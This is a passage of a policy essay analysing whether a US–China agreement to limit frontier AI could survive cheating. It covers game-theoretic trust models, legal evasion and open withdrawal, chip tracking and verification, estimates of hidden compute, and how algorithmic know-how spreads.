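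With these payoffs, a trustworthy state would comply with a single deal only if it were at least 50 per cent sure that its rival was trustworthy. If it is only 20 per cent sure, the two states can still reach cooperation through two deals, provided the first is between 40 and about 67 per cent as important as the second. If the first deal were less important than that, an untrustworthy state would comply with it in order to cheat on the second, and if it were more important, even a trustworthy state would not risk complying. Within this range only trustworthy states comply with the first deal, so two of them can recognise each other and go on to the second. Kydd concludes that some suitable first deal exists however low the initial trust, but the range narrows quickly, to between 20 and 25 per cent when trust is 10 per cent.

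A first deal that requires no sacrifice does little to build trust. The AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing is such a deal, since a government with a covert project loses nothing by joining it. Kydd's main example of a costly signal is Mikhail Gorbachev's military withdrawal from Europe in the late 1980s, which an expansionist Soviet leader would not have ordered.

Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on people playing the game in a laboratory. As Kydd's model predicts, trustworthy players recognised one another best when the first deal was of intermediate importance. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. Governments have staff, intelligence services and months to think, which laboratory subjects lack, but the result is still a reason to doubt that two suspicious governments would find the narrow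 range in which reassurance works.

Offensive realists, who think anarchy pushes states to seek as much power as they can, go further and argue that a state can almost never be confident of another's intentions and has to assume the worst. In the formulas, this means setting *p* at zero, or *q* at one, whatever the evidence. A state that did so would reject nearly every agreement, including some that would make it safer.

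Charles Glaser, also a realist, rejects this conclusion in *Realists as Optimists* (1994). He accepts that states live under anarchy and have to look after themselves, but argues that self-help does not always mean competition. A state that competes can lose an arms race, or alarm a rival that wanted only security and turn it into an enemy. A government should therefore compare the risk of being cheated with the risk of racing, and when racing is more dangerous, cooperation is the safer form of self-help. In terms of the payoffs, Glaser objects that pessimists focus on the danger of *S* and treat *P* as if it were safe.

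John Mearsheimer later objected that Glaser's theory is normative, in that it describes what states should do rather than what they actually do. This objection hardly weakens the theory as an answer to whether refusing an AI limit is rational. It matters more to a government estimating *q*, because a rival may not behave as Glaser thinks it should.

### Which game an AI limit would be

Many people who think an AI race is unavoidable assume it is a prisoner's dilemma. The post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash's version of this view: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues instead that superintelligence is so dangerous that a race to build it is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each state would rather cooperate, but should race if the other does.

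*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it built. The type of game depends on how bad the states think losing control would be, relative to what they would gain from winning safely.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, the formulas imply that both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. With more uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

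When one state is ahead, the other must be more afraid before it will pause. The laggard would probably lose a contest in which both were careful, so cutting corners is its best chance of winning. At some levels of fear, the leader therefore pauses while the laggard races. This supports one part of Dodge and Hochberg's case, because the country that is behind has the stronger reason to break a limit, but that reason has nothing to do with its political system. The model leaves out secrecy, detection and response, so it cannot show how much verification would reduce the temptation to break a limit.

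Roussel and colleagues add that fear of losing control is growing, citing open letters from researchers, polls of Americans and the founding of government AI safety institutes. These are weak evidence of what leaders in either capital would do if they saw a chance to win.

Readers of *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project plan for the United States and China to pause frontier AI together, have had a similar argument. Some think that two governments frightened enough to adopt such a plan would be too frightened to run covert projects. Others answer that each side can always gain an advantage by building an AI somewhat more powerful than is best for both, so more fearful governments would agree on a lower cap and then cheat on that.

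The second group is right about small breaches. Suppose the cap is set where a little more capability would bring the two countries together as much harm as benefit. A country that secretly goes slightly beyond it keeps the strategic advantage for itself but shares the added danger with its rival. Even so, the advantage from a small breach is also small, and may not be worth the cost and risk of a secret programme. Nor does this argument show that a country would gain by building a system it expected to lose control of. Fear discourages that larger breach only if leaders fear their own AI. A leader who thinks only the rival's project would go wrong still has a strong reason to cheat.

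The outcome of Gan's game depends heavily on what leaders value. His payoffs combine the value of surviving a catastrophe with the extra value of strategic control. The first row below is his own example, and the other two apply his formulas to different values with the same risks and costs.

| Value of survival | Value of control | *T* | *R* | *P* | *S* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
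| 2 | 3 | 3.2 | 2.95 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Chicken |
| 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.85 | 1.9 | 3.0 | Complying is always better |

Chicken is a game in which each side would like to exploit the other but fears mutual defiance most. In the middle row, a state still gains by cheating, but one that discovers a breach does slightly better by continuing to comply than by joining a race, so its threat to resume development is not credible. Gan finds the same problem when he assumes that a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. At the start of the pause, the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so no amount of monitoring can deter its rival.

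A government that wants an AI limit because it fears a race can be easy to exploit. If only one government is terrified of a race, the other can cheat and expect no response. Jervis saw the same danger in any relationship that one side cannot bear to break.

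## Secret breach, legal evasion and open withdrawal

The payoff *T* stands for what a state gains by cheating, but a state can also get ahead under an AI limit without cheating. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, as the MIRI draft does. A member that exceeds the cap in a hidden data centre commits a secret breach. A member whose researchers achieve the forbidden capability within 10^24 FLOP evades the limit legally, because it keeps to the text but defeats the purpose. A member might also spend eight years buying chips for permitted uses, then openly withdraw and sprint by turning them all to training.

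A secret breach, legal evasion and open withdrawal could each leave the other side equally far behind. Only the secret breach, such as a hidden data centre, involves a lie, and inspectors searching for undeclared chips would find nothing wrong in a country that evaded the limits legally or withdrew openly.

Dodge and Hochberg make both kinds of complaint without separating them. They charge that Beijing intends to cheat, which is a complaint about secret breaches. They also argue that AI is a general-purpose capability, so treating it as a weapon that negotiators can count and cap is a category error. This second complaint would apply even if every government were honest.

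### Better methods under a fixed cap

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, distinguishes several ways around it. A hidden cluster of chips is a problem of detection, while a run split across firms or countries is a problem of accounting, because someone has to add up the pieces and decide whose run it was. More efficient training gets more capability from the same amount of computation, so a run that fully complies may still produce what the threshold was meant to prevent.

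If training methods become *A* times as efficient after the parties sign, a run of *C* FLOP achieves what would have taken *A* × *C* FLOP at signing. The cap limits *C* but not *A*. If negotiators chose 10^24 FLOP because the capability they feared took 8 × 10^24, a lawful run could reach that capability once efficiency had doubled three times.

Negotiators could lower the cap as methods improved. If efficiency doubled every year, an illustrative rate, the cap would have to fall about a thousandfold in ten years, to 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most the MIRI draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities, could finish a run of that size in about a day and a half. Lowering the cap would therefore prevent legal evasion but make a secret breach much easier. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He thinks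 a deal between states that distrust each other becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, since anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

The MIRI draft instead bans the research itself. Developing a better training method then becomes a breach rather than a loophole, and inspectors have to look for prohibited research as well as physical facilities.

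A cap on training also leaves out the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A model that reasons at length before answering, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, often does better than when it answers at once. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A thousand attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which would be only one fifty-thousandth of the cap even if it counted as training.

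Tillman (2026), in *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, thinks that using more computation at test time has probably sped up general AI progress, mainly through long chains of reasoning that developers train models to produce. Part of the gain therefore needs training, which a well-drafted cap would count. But once a model has learned to reason at length, its owner can use more computation on each question without another training run. Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is finished. He does not think training compute can permanently serve as a proxy for capability.

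Split runs are harder to classify. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP in one country, then send the weights to a partner in a second country and on to a third for the same amount of training in each. The model would have taken 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total, although no site exceeded the cap. If the agreement counts all the computation behind a model, this is a breach, but inspectors can establish it only by connecting records from all three countries. If it counts each site separately, the training is legal. Better drafting would settle which rule applies, but a fixed amount of computation would still not correspond to a fixed level of capability.

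Legal evasion is less one-sided than a secret breach because both parties may do it. If American and Chinese researchers improve their methods at the same pace, the cap may fail to prevent dangerous AI, but neither country has been exploited. If one country's researchers are better, that country pulls ahead, and its rival can object to the relative gains but can't point to a violation. If the rival left in protest, it would be the one ending the agreement.

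### Chips as "dry tinder"

Open withdrawal is most dangerous under an agreement that lets computing power grow. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends such an agreement. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The deal holds back software from about 2030, but the world's stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and roughly another hundredfold by 2040.

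Fear of cheating is one reason for this design. The plan makes AI research public, so covert projects would also get better algorithms. Chips, however, sit in buildings that inspectors can watch and guards can defend. More chips would also let developers choose safer methods that need more computation.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the chips that accumulate lawfully under the deal would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal failed. In such an explosion, AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. He calls the chips "dry tinder" because they do no harm while the deal lasts. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, Davidson calculates, the explosion would run 25 times as fast if the deal broke down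 in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040, so what would have taken a year could take two weeks, or as little as a day.

Those figures are probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result, take a fixed time however many chips are available. If such steps make up two months of the original year and chips speed up everything else, the explosion takes about 73 days in 2033 and 61 days in 2040, so the second hundredfold increase in computing power makes little difference. Two months is still a short time for a government to notice, decide and act.

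Software advances also accumulate. Companies in the scenario are allowed to study new algorithms as long as they publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A state that withdrew could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately.

The build-up would also change who was likely to win a race. Davidson notes that the United States holds 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power before the deal and China holds 8 per cent, but that by 2040 the shares are 35 and 20 per cent. The American lead would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one without any breach of the deal, so an American official could refuse these terms even if certain that China would never cheat.

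Davidson leans towards the reverse arrangement, in which the agreement stops the growth of hardware and lets software advance slowly. A country that withdrew would then have fewer chips to use, and governments could add chips later if the approach failed, which is much easier than persuading them to destroy valuable data centres. But software advances leak to covert projects, as he acknowledges. Letting hardware grow therefore keeps a secret breach small but makes withdrawal more dangerous, while letting software grow does the opposite. Davidson is unsure which is safer and thinks the AI Futures Project is too.

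### Putting the chips within the rival's reach

Kokotajlo and colleagues recognise the problem and propose a remedy they call mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres built after the deal would be in Mongolia, close to China, and new Chinese ones would be in Canada, close to the United States. Their chips would keep running only while the other country sent encrypted "continue" messages. If the deal collapsed, neither country could defend its distant data centres, but each could destroy its own before the other seized them. Both would then fall back on reserves that were outside the rival's reach and roughly matched the balance of power before the deal. The data centres would be placed close to the rival because a country might be able to keep control of more distant ones, or the two countries might fight over them.

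If the plan worked, a state that withdrew would lose most of what it had built up, which would remove much of the reason to sprint. But someone has to order the destruction quickly. Davidson thinks a delay of days, in finding the breach or in destroying the chips, could be fatal, since the intelligence explosion might already be over. He also points out that the nuclear analogy works against the plan. Fear of retaliation keeps a nuclear power from attacking, but here it might keep the compliant party from enforcing the deal, since that party would lose its own data centres if it destroyed the defector's.

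Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that exposed data centres could tempt a rival to strike first, or lead a government to destroy them in response to a false alarm. Nuclear missiles on submarines deter because they would survive an attack, but these data centres would not. Friedman also complains that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a reader, Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that Canada is a soft target for the United States. Zvi does not think this is an especially hard part of the plan if the economics work out.

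Another approach is to restrict withdrawal. *Article XV* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a state leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help the treaty's agency certify that the state will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. A government that wanted to race to build such AI would presumably refuse to cooperate, but it would then be in open breach, and the other parties would have had some warning. The clause would be of little use if those parties needed more time to respond than the departing state needed to build dangerous AI.

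### How likely each failure is

One *AI 2040* author gives about a 50 per cent chance that such a deal breaks down or degrades significantly in its first ten years, relying on a co-author's analysis, whose estimate Friedman reports as roughly 48 per cent. The author gives about a 20 per cent chance that, over the same period, a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on track to and so forces the other parties to act. The author thinks a covert project would be slightly worse than a breakdown, but not by enough to outweigh its lower probability.

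These estimates are judgments, because no AI limit has existed long enough, if one has existed at all, to supply a failure rate. "Degrades" also covers many outcomes milder than a sprint, and the two outcomes can overlap, because the discovery of a covert project might break the deal. The 50 per cent figure also supports the author's argument that a complete shutdown of AI development would be worse than the plan in *AI 2040*. The ranking is still notable because it comes from people who took cheating seriously enough to design the whole plan around it. Astral Codex Ten also ranks the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of moving slowly and hidden chips second, but this is not an independent opinion because Alexander took part in the project.

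The risk of collapse also increases the incentive to cheat, because a state that expects the deal to end soon has less to lose by being caught. A 50 per cent chance of collapse over ten years is equivalent to about 6.7 per cent a year if the risk is constant. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a detection lag of up to six years was tolerable. If the 0.9 reflects impatience alone, the chance of collapse lowers the discount factor to about 0.84 and the longest tolerable lag to three years.

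### Being right about the limit and wrong about cheating

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) respond to sceptics who say that a cheat-proof deal would need futuristic technology. They argue that the United States and China could simply give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. If this meant that no company could break the rules unnoticed, the auditors might still learn of a new training method that made the cap obsolete, or see exactly how many chips each country had accumulated, without anyone having broken a rule. The parties could use this information to revise the cap or plan for a collapse, but they would have to agree on what to do. As Friedman argues, monitoring can help show whether a state has violated an obligation, but it cannot give the state a reason to stay as technology, leaders and relative power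 change.

A sceptic who is wrong about cheating can therefore still be right that a limit will fail. Inspectors could refute the claim that an AI cap will not hold because China will hide its data centres. The claim that it will not hold because methods improve and governments change their minds is stronger in one respect, since it does not depend on successful concealment or bad faith.

The risk of open withdrawal is a weaker reason for refusing to sign than the risk of secret breach. The realist objection is that a limit can leave the compliant party worse off than no limit, and a secret breach could do that because only one side is racing. When a state withdraws openly, the other side knows immediately, still has its own chips and researchers, and can start racing too. It is trapped only if the leaver's breakout time is shorter than the time it needs to respond, which becomes more likely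 as the resources for rapid development accumulate. Without an agreement, the two countries would have been racing from the start. The agreement's collapse is therefore a reason not to have signed only to the extent that the later race is more dangerous than the one it postponed, or that the compliant party is in a worse position to compete.

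## How much computing power could be hidden

A state that secretly breaks a cap on training needs chips the other parties do not know about, or a way to misuse the chips they do know about. Dodge and Hochberg think computing time is hard to inspect or cap. If they are right, a covert project could grow as large as its government wished. Most researchers who have designed inspection schemes disagree. They accept that some chips would go undetected, and the argument is about how many.

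### What a large training run leaves behind

Frontier training runs last months and need very large machines. The most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), it contained about $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. The power needs of the leading machines were doubling every year. If the trends continued, the largest machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips and need 9 gigawatts. Nearly all this electricity turns into heat, so a large site also needs a lot of cooling equipment and may show up in infrared satellite images.

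The chips depend on very few companies. Scher and colleagues note in their MIRI draft that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips require.

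A frontier model also takes a lot of people to build. The published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Counting chips is a more useful way to look for hidden computing power than measuring electricity use. Frontier AI requires chips, which is one reason the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising areas for verification. Electricity has too many other uses. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, considers an American national project needing 7.4 gigawatts and concludes that chips would limit it before energy did. A large country could easily power a much smaller hidden site, and the extra demand might not stand out.

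### Counting chips and tracking sales

Inspectors would start at the chip factories, the stage with the fewest sites to watch. They could install cameras and make surprise counts of components at each stage of production to check that the finished chips and destroyed rejects add up to what went in. This needs no new technology, though governments and companies would have to let the inspectors in. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares such rules to American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers and pharmacies that handle these medicines have to register with the government and accept inspections.

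After a sale, inspectors would need to know that the chips are still where their owners say. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. The samples can be small. If 1 per cent of registered chips are missing, a check of 500 has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, such as 300,000 out of 300 million, the same check has a 39 per cent chance, but a sample of about 4,600 raises that to 99 per cent. Chips also break and clerks make mistakes, so one missing chip would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of cheating.

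*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that physical inspections of data centres could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. A less intrusive option is to work out each chip's location from how quickly it exchanges messages with servers around the world. The chip would sign those messages with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so this method probably has to wait for more secure chips.

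Sampling works only for chips on the register. New chips would enter it at the factory, but nobody has kept a complete record of those already sold. Baker and colleagues call existing chips a challenge but think that inspectors could perhaps trace many of them.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Inspectors could look for unregistered chips using satellite images, news reports, suppliers' documents and visits to suspect sites. Baker and colleagues treat all of these methods as supplements, because a well-hidden data centre might escape them all. Scher and Thiergart likewise recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than hoping to detect secret data centres.

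People are a better source of information, and one that governments can use now. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, all of which have precedents in other fields. It is unclear how well these would work against a government that vets and watches its staff.

The risk of exposure depends heavily on how many people know about the project. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others, a project with 500 people has a 92 per cent chance of exposure within a year, while one with 50 has a 22 per cent chance. A government could lower the individual risk by choosing only loyal staff. It will also need fewer researchers as AI systems do more of the research, though people will still have to build and repair the data centres.

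### Checking how declared chips are used

A complete register would show where the chips are, but not whether they are running approved models or training forbidden ones.

Under the usual proposal, the owner declares what its chips have done, and inspectors check that the declarations are true and that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a violation. They could re-run random segments of a declared training run to see whether they get nearly the same result. They could also attach devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure how much power the chips draw. In another version, the chips themselves keep a signed record of their work.

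Most of this equipment does not yet exist in a form that would withstand a determined government. The security features in today's chips have a mixed record at best. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies in 2024. Flaws in the hardware might require replacing the chips, and 4 million new H100s would cost about $120 billion. Separate devices avoid the worst of this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them for security alone. But precise checks might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

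*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. The scheme requires simple verification devices in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have checked, where computers could test declarations without revealing the secrets in them. Baker and colleagues agree that the technology is not ready. They expect that cheaters could get round both the chips' own security features and the separate verification devices until research has made substantial progress.

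If governments signed an agreement sooner, they would need more access to chips to make up for weaker monitoring technology. According to the notes to *Article VII* of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty, chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring. Inspectors would therefore have to stay on site or have the chips switched off until better methods were ready. It is easy to verify that a chip is off, but its owner then cannot use it. As a compromise, Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips so that each group can still answer users' questions but cannot take part efficiently in a large training run. They think this would probably require only minor changes to existing technology.

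The uneven state of the technology matters because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a rational cheater will cheat wherever in the system it is least likely to be caught. Excellent factory records would not help much if nobody could tell what declared chips were doing.

### Estimates of what would escape

One of the MIRI researchers who defend the draft agreement guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring worldwide. The guess assumes that governments fear superintelligence enough to accept intrusive inspections, and that they find the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones. It is not based on a model, and the researcher says that nobody knows the true number. The number of hidden chips should fall over time as they wear out.

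AI 2040 modelled how much computing power a single government could divert. It assumed that China began preparing a year before the deal and that both China and the United States acted competently. Under those assumptions, it estimated with 80 per cent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The median was near 0.5 per cent, or about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate included only what China could take without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, so the United States might still have grounds for suspicion.

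The two estimates are closer than they look. The AI 2040 median implies a world stock of about 300 million H100-equivalents at the start of the deal. The top of the MIRI range would be 0.17 per cent of that, which is within the AI 2040 interval. But the MIRI figure covers every unmonitored chip in the world, so a single covert project would presumably have fewer. It also assumes an agreement signed soon, when there are fewer chips that could go unmonitored.

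In the branch of the AI 2040 scenario where China runs a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the team's median estimate of 1.5 million. A member of the team has pointed out that the median does not account for detection. It is an estimate of the computing power a government could divert by the time the deal starts, but a covert project would then have to operate for years without being noticed. A smaller project has fewer sites and staff that could expose it, so 500,000 is a reasonable assumption for one that stays undetected. It is still within the team's interval of about 300,000 to 4.2 million.

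The team expects a covert project to have about 30 times less computing power than the leading developers had before the deal, according to a comment under Zvi's post. If the project had 500,000 H100-equivalents, a leading developer would have had about 15 million. Such a project would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of building AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected, according to the same comment. That estimate depends on the team's modelling of many things besides chips, and the team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

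The physical size of these hidden stocks is easier to estimate. An H100 costs about $30,000 and needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance per watt was improving by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, the same work would need about two-thirds less power after four years.

| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Cost at H100 prices | Power with H100s | Power with chips four years newer |
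|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $300 million | 14 MW | 4 MW |
| 500,000 | $15 billion | 700 MW | 220 MW |
| 1.5 million | $45 billion | 2,100 MW | 650 MW |

A stock of 10,000 chips would fit in one modest data centre, yet it could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft, in under three days. A stock of 1.5 million would need about twice as much power as Colossus, even with the newer chips. Running that many would require a large construction programme, and many people would know about at least part of it.

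### What the objectors can reply

All these estimates depend on what happens before the agreement. The AI 2040 team assumed China would have one year to prepare, but a government that expected a limit could start earlier, and negotiations over inspections would give it plenty of warning. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had already brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, more than the top of the MIRI range.

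Chips smuggled past American officials are not necessarily hidden from Chinese officials, and a Chinese government that wanted the agreement to work could find and declare many of them. The MIRI guess depends on such cooperation, but the objection is that Beijing would only pretend to cooperate. If it did, the upper part of the AI 2040 range would be a better guide than anything in the MIRI range. The United States could also hide chips while pretending to cooperate, and it would have far more of them on its territory.

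China's own chip industry is a more lasting problem, because foreign suppliers' records do not cover chips that Chinese companies design and make at home. Chan, a Brookings Institution scholar, told a US House committee that China is pursuing a "full-stack approach", from chips to applications (Chan 2026). He also said that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI throughout the economy rather than to build artificial general intelligence. If that is true, they have less reason to run a covert project.

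For now, China produces few AI chips. IFP, an American think tank, expects Huawei's peak output to fall well short of Chinese demand. It estimated that without chip exports to China or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. China would therefore find it hard to divert a large stock of chips from its own factories without leaving its companies visibly short. As Chinese production grows, however, counting chips will depend increasingly on inspectors inside the factories, and a treaty that gave them no access would have a serious gap.

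The third difficulty is that large models may not always need to be trained at a single site. Developers have usually trained them in one place because the chips need to exchange a great deal of data, but researchers have been reducing that need. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes Google DeepMind experiments in which methods that need much less communication performed about as well as ordinary training. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards, so the experiments did not show that these methods work as well for the largest models.

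A sensible treaty would assume that a large training run can be spread across many small sites. Harack and colleagues include this among their deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still think that states could verify rules on data centres, as long as the rules cover small sites as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the MIRI draft had a weakness of this kind, because cheaters could have spread their chips over sites too small to require registration. MIRI has since tightened its definition of a site that must register. In its simulations, which extrapolate from smaller published experiments, the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites.

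Scattering the chips makes satellite images and power records much less useful, since no single site stands out. But the project still has to obtain just as many chips, and it needs more people in more places. MIRI estimates that a secret network under its rules would have tens of thousands of sites, all needing visits from technicians, and that inspecting one might reveal its links to others. It concludes that such a network would be highly unlikely to stay secret. That seems right for a large network built after chip tracking began, but the conclusion is less certain for a smaller one that used chips from before the agreement.

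### How the answer changes as the stock grows

A government could probably hide tens of thousands of H100-equivalents today, and one that prepared well might hide hundreds of thousands. It would have great difficulty hiding enough to match the leading developers, because the supply of chips would reveal the project even if the buildings went undetected. Dodge and Hochberg are therefore right that a breach could stay hidden, but wrong that computing power can't be inspected. A state can hide covert projects up to a certain size, and that size is growing.

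An early agreement would leave much less computing power to hide, because every year without one adds chips that nobody has tracked from the factory. If a cheater can divert 0.5 per cent of the world's stock, it gets 150,000 H100-equivalents when the stock is 30 million and 1.5 million when the stock is 300 million.

Once tracking has begun, growth in the world's computing power can help the side that complies. With the hundredfold growth that AI 2040 assumes by 2033, a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would fall from 0.5 per cent of the world total to 0.005 per cent, and its owner would have little chance of bringing more computing power to a race than everyone else. If the agreement stopped chip production, the hidden stock would keep roughly the same share. If governments also destroyed their declared chips, it would matter as much as hidden warheads do after disarmament.

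Inspectors would also have to become more accurate as the world's computing power grows. After a hundredfold increase, the world would have about 30 billion H100-equivalents. Losing track of only 0.01 per cent of them would give cheaters another 3 million, twice as many as they had to begin with. The margin of error in checking declared data centres matters even more. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the work done there, the other 1 per cent would be equivalent to 3 million H100s at the start of the deal and 300 million in 2033. A cheater might then not need a secret building. Baker and colleagues therefore think that separate monitoring devices would work best in the early years of an agreement, when a small undeclared fraction is less of a concern.

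The hardware needed for a given amount of computing power also shrinks over time. On the efficiency trend used above, 500,000 H100-equivalents need 700 megawatts with H100s but under 40 with chips ten years newer. Baker and colleagues conclude that no inspection system is likely to stop cheaters indefinitely from obtaining a fixed amount of computing power. They would use verification to monitor frontier AI, so that governments understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If this work took longer than expected, governments could gain time by limiting chip manufacture, though at considerable cost.

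## Know-how that spreads: algorithms, open models and researchers

A covert project's capabilities depend on its methods as well as its chips. If better methods let 1,000 chips do what used to take 100,000, inspectors could find 99 per cent of a project's hardware and still achieve little. Sceptics conclude that know-how would let some projects get around any cap.

Algorithms are much harder to control than missiles, which are built in factories, are in one place at a time, and can be counted and destroyed in front of inspectors. Someone who discovers an algorithm can give it away and still have it, a researcher can carry it abroad in her head, and no government can recall it once it is published. RAND, an American research organisation, contrasts these insights with a model's weights, which a developer can keep on a few guarded servers. The insights are scattered through code, documents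 and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND still thinks they can be protected.

The methods also improve quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates are closer to threefold a year.

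### How much computation a new idea needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a study that MIRI cites, suggests that researchers can find better methods without huge experiments, so controlling chips may not be enough to control know-how. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and calculated the computing power of the hardware.

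About two-thirds of the innovations used hardware with less computing power than 16 H100s, the MIRI draft's threshold for chips outside monitored facilities. About two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP, the draft's threshold for training runs that need no approval. Even if perfectly enforced, the draft's chip rules would have blocked only about a third of these innovations. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed half of them.

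One of the 36 is the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Its inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. A single H100 running at half its rated peak could repeat those experiments in under a day.

These figures leave out a lot of computation. Barnett counted only published experiments, not the failed attempts before them or most of the later work to confirm that an idea holds up in larger models. He also had no access to the methods of closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he excluded the later stages of training. On the other hand, researchers short of chips would probably have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner, so some of the innovations may have needed less computation than they used.

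The requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. That many chips is far more than the MIRI draft would let anyone keep unmonitored, but only a tenth of MIRI's lowest guess for how many would escape monitoring worldwide.

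Barnett also concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival states, which already have enough chips for it. This is a problem for Dodge and Hochberg, who want to rely on such controls instead of a treaty. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to make a similar point. DeepSeek reported training it in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are weaker than H100s, while a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better took 30.8 million hours on H100s. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but if they are roughly right, know-how can partly make up for a shortage of chips, whether a treaty or an embargo caused it.

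### Whether small ideas work at large scale

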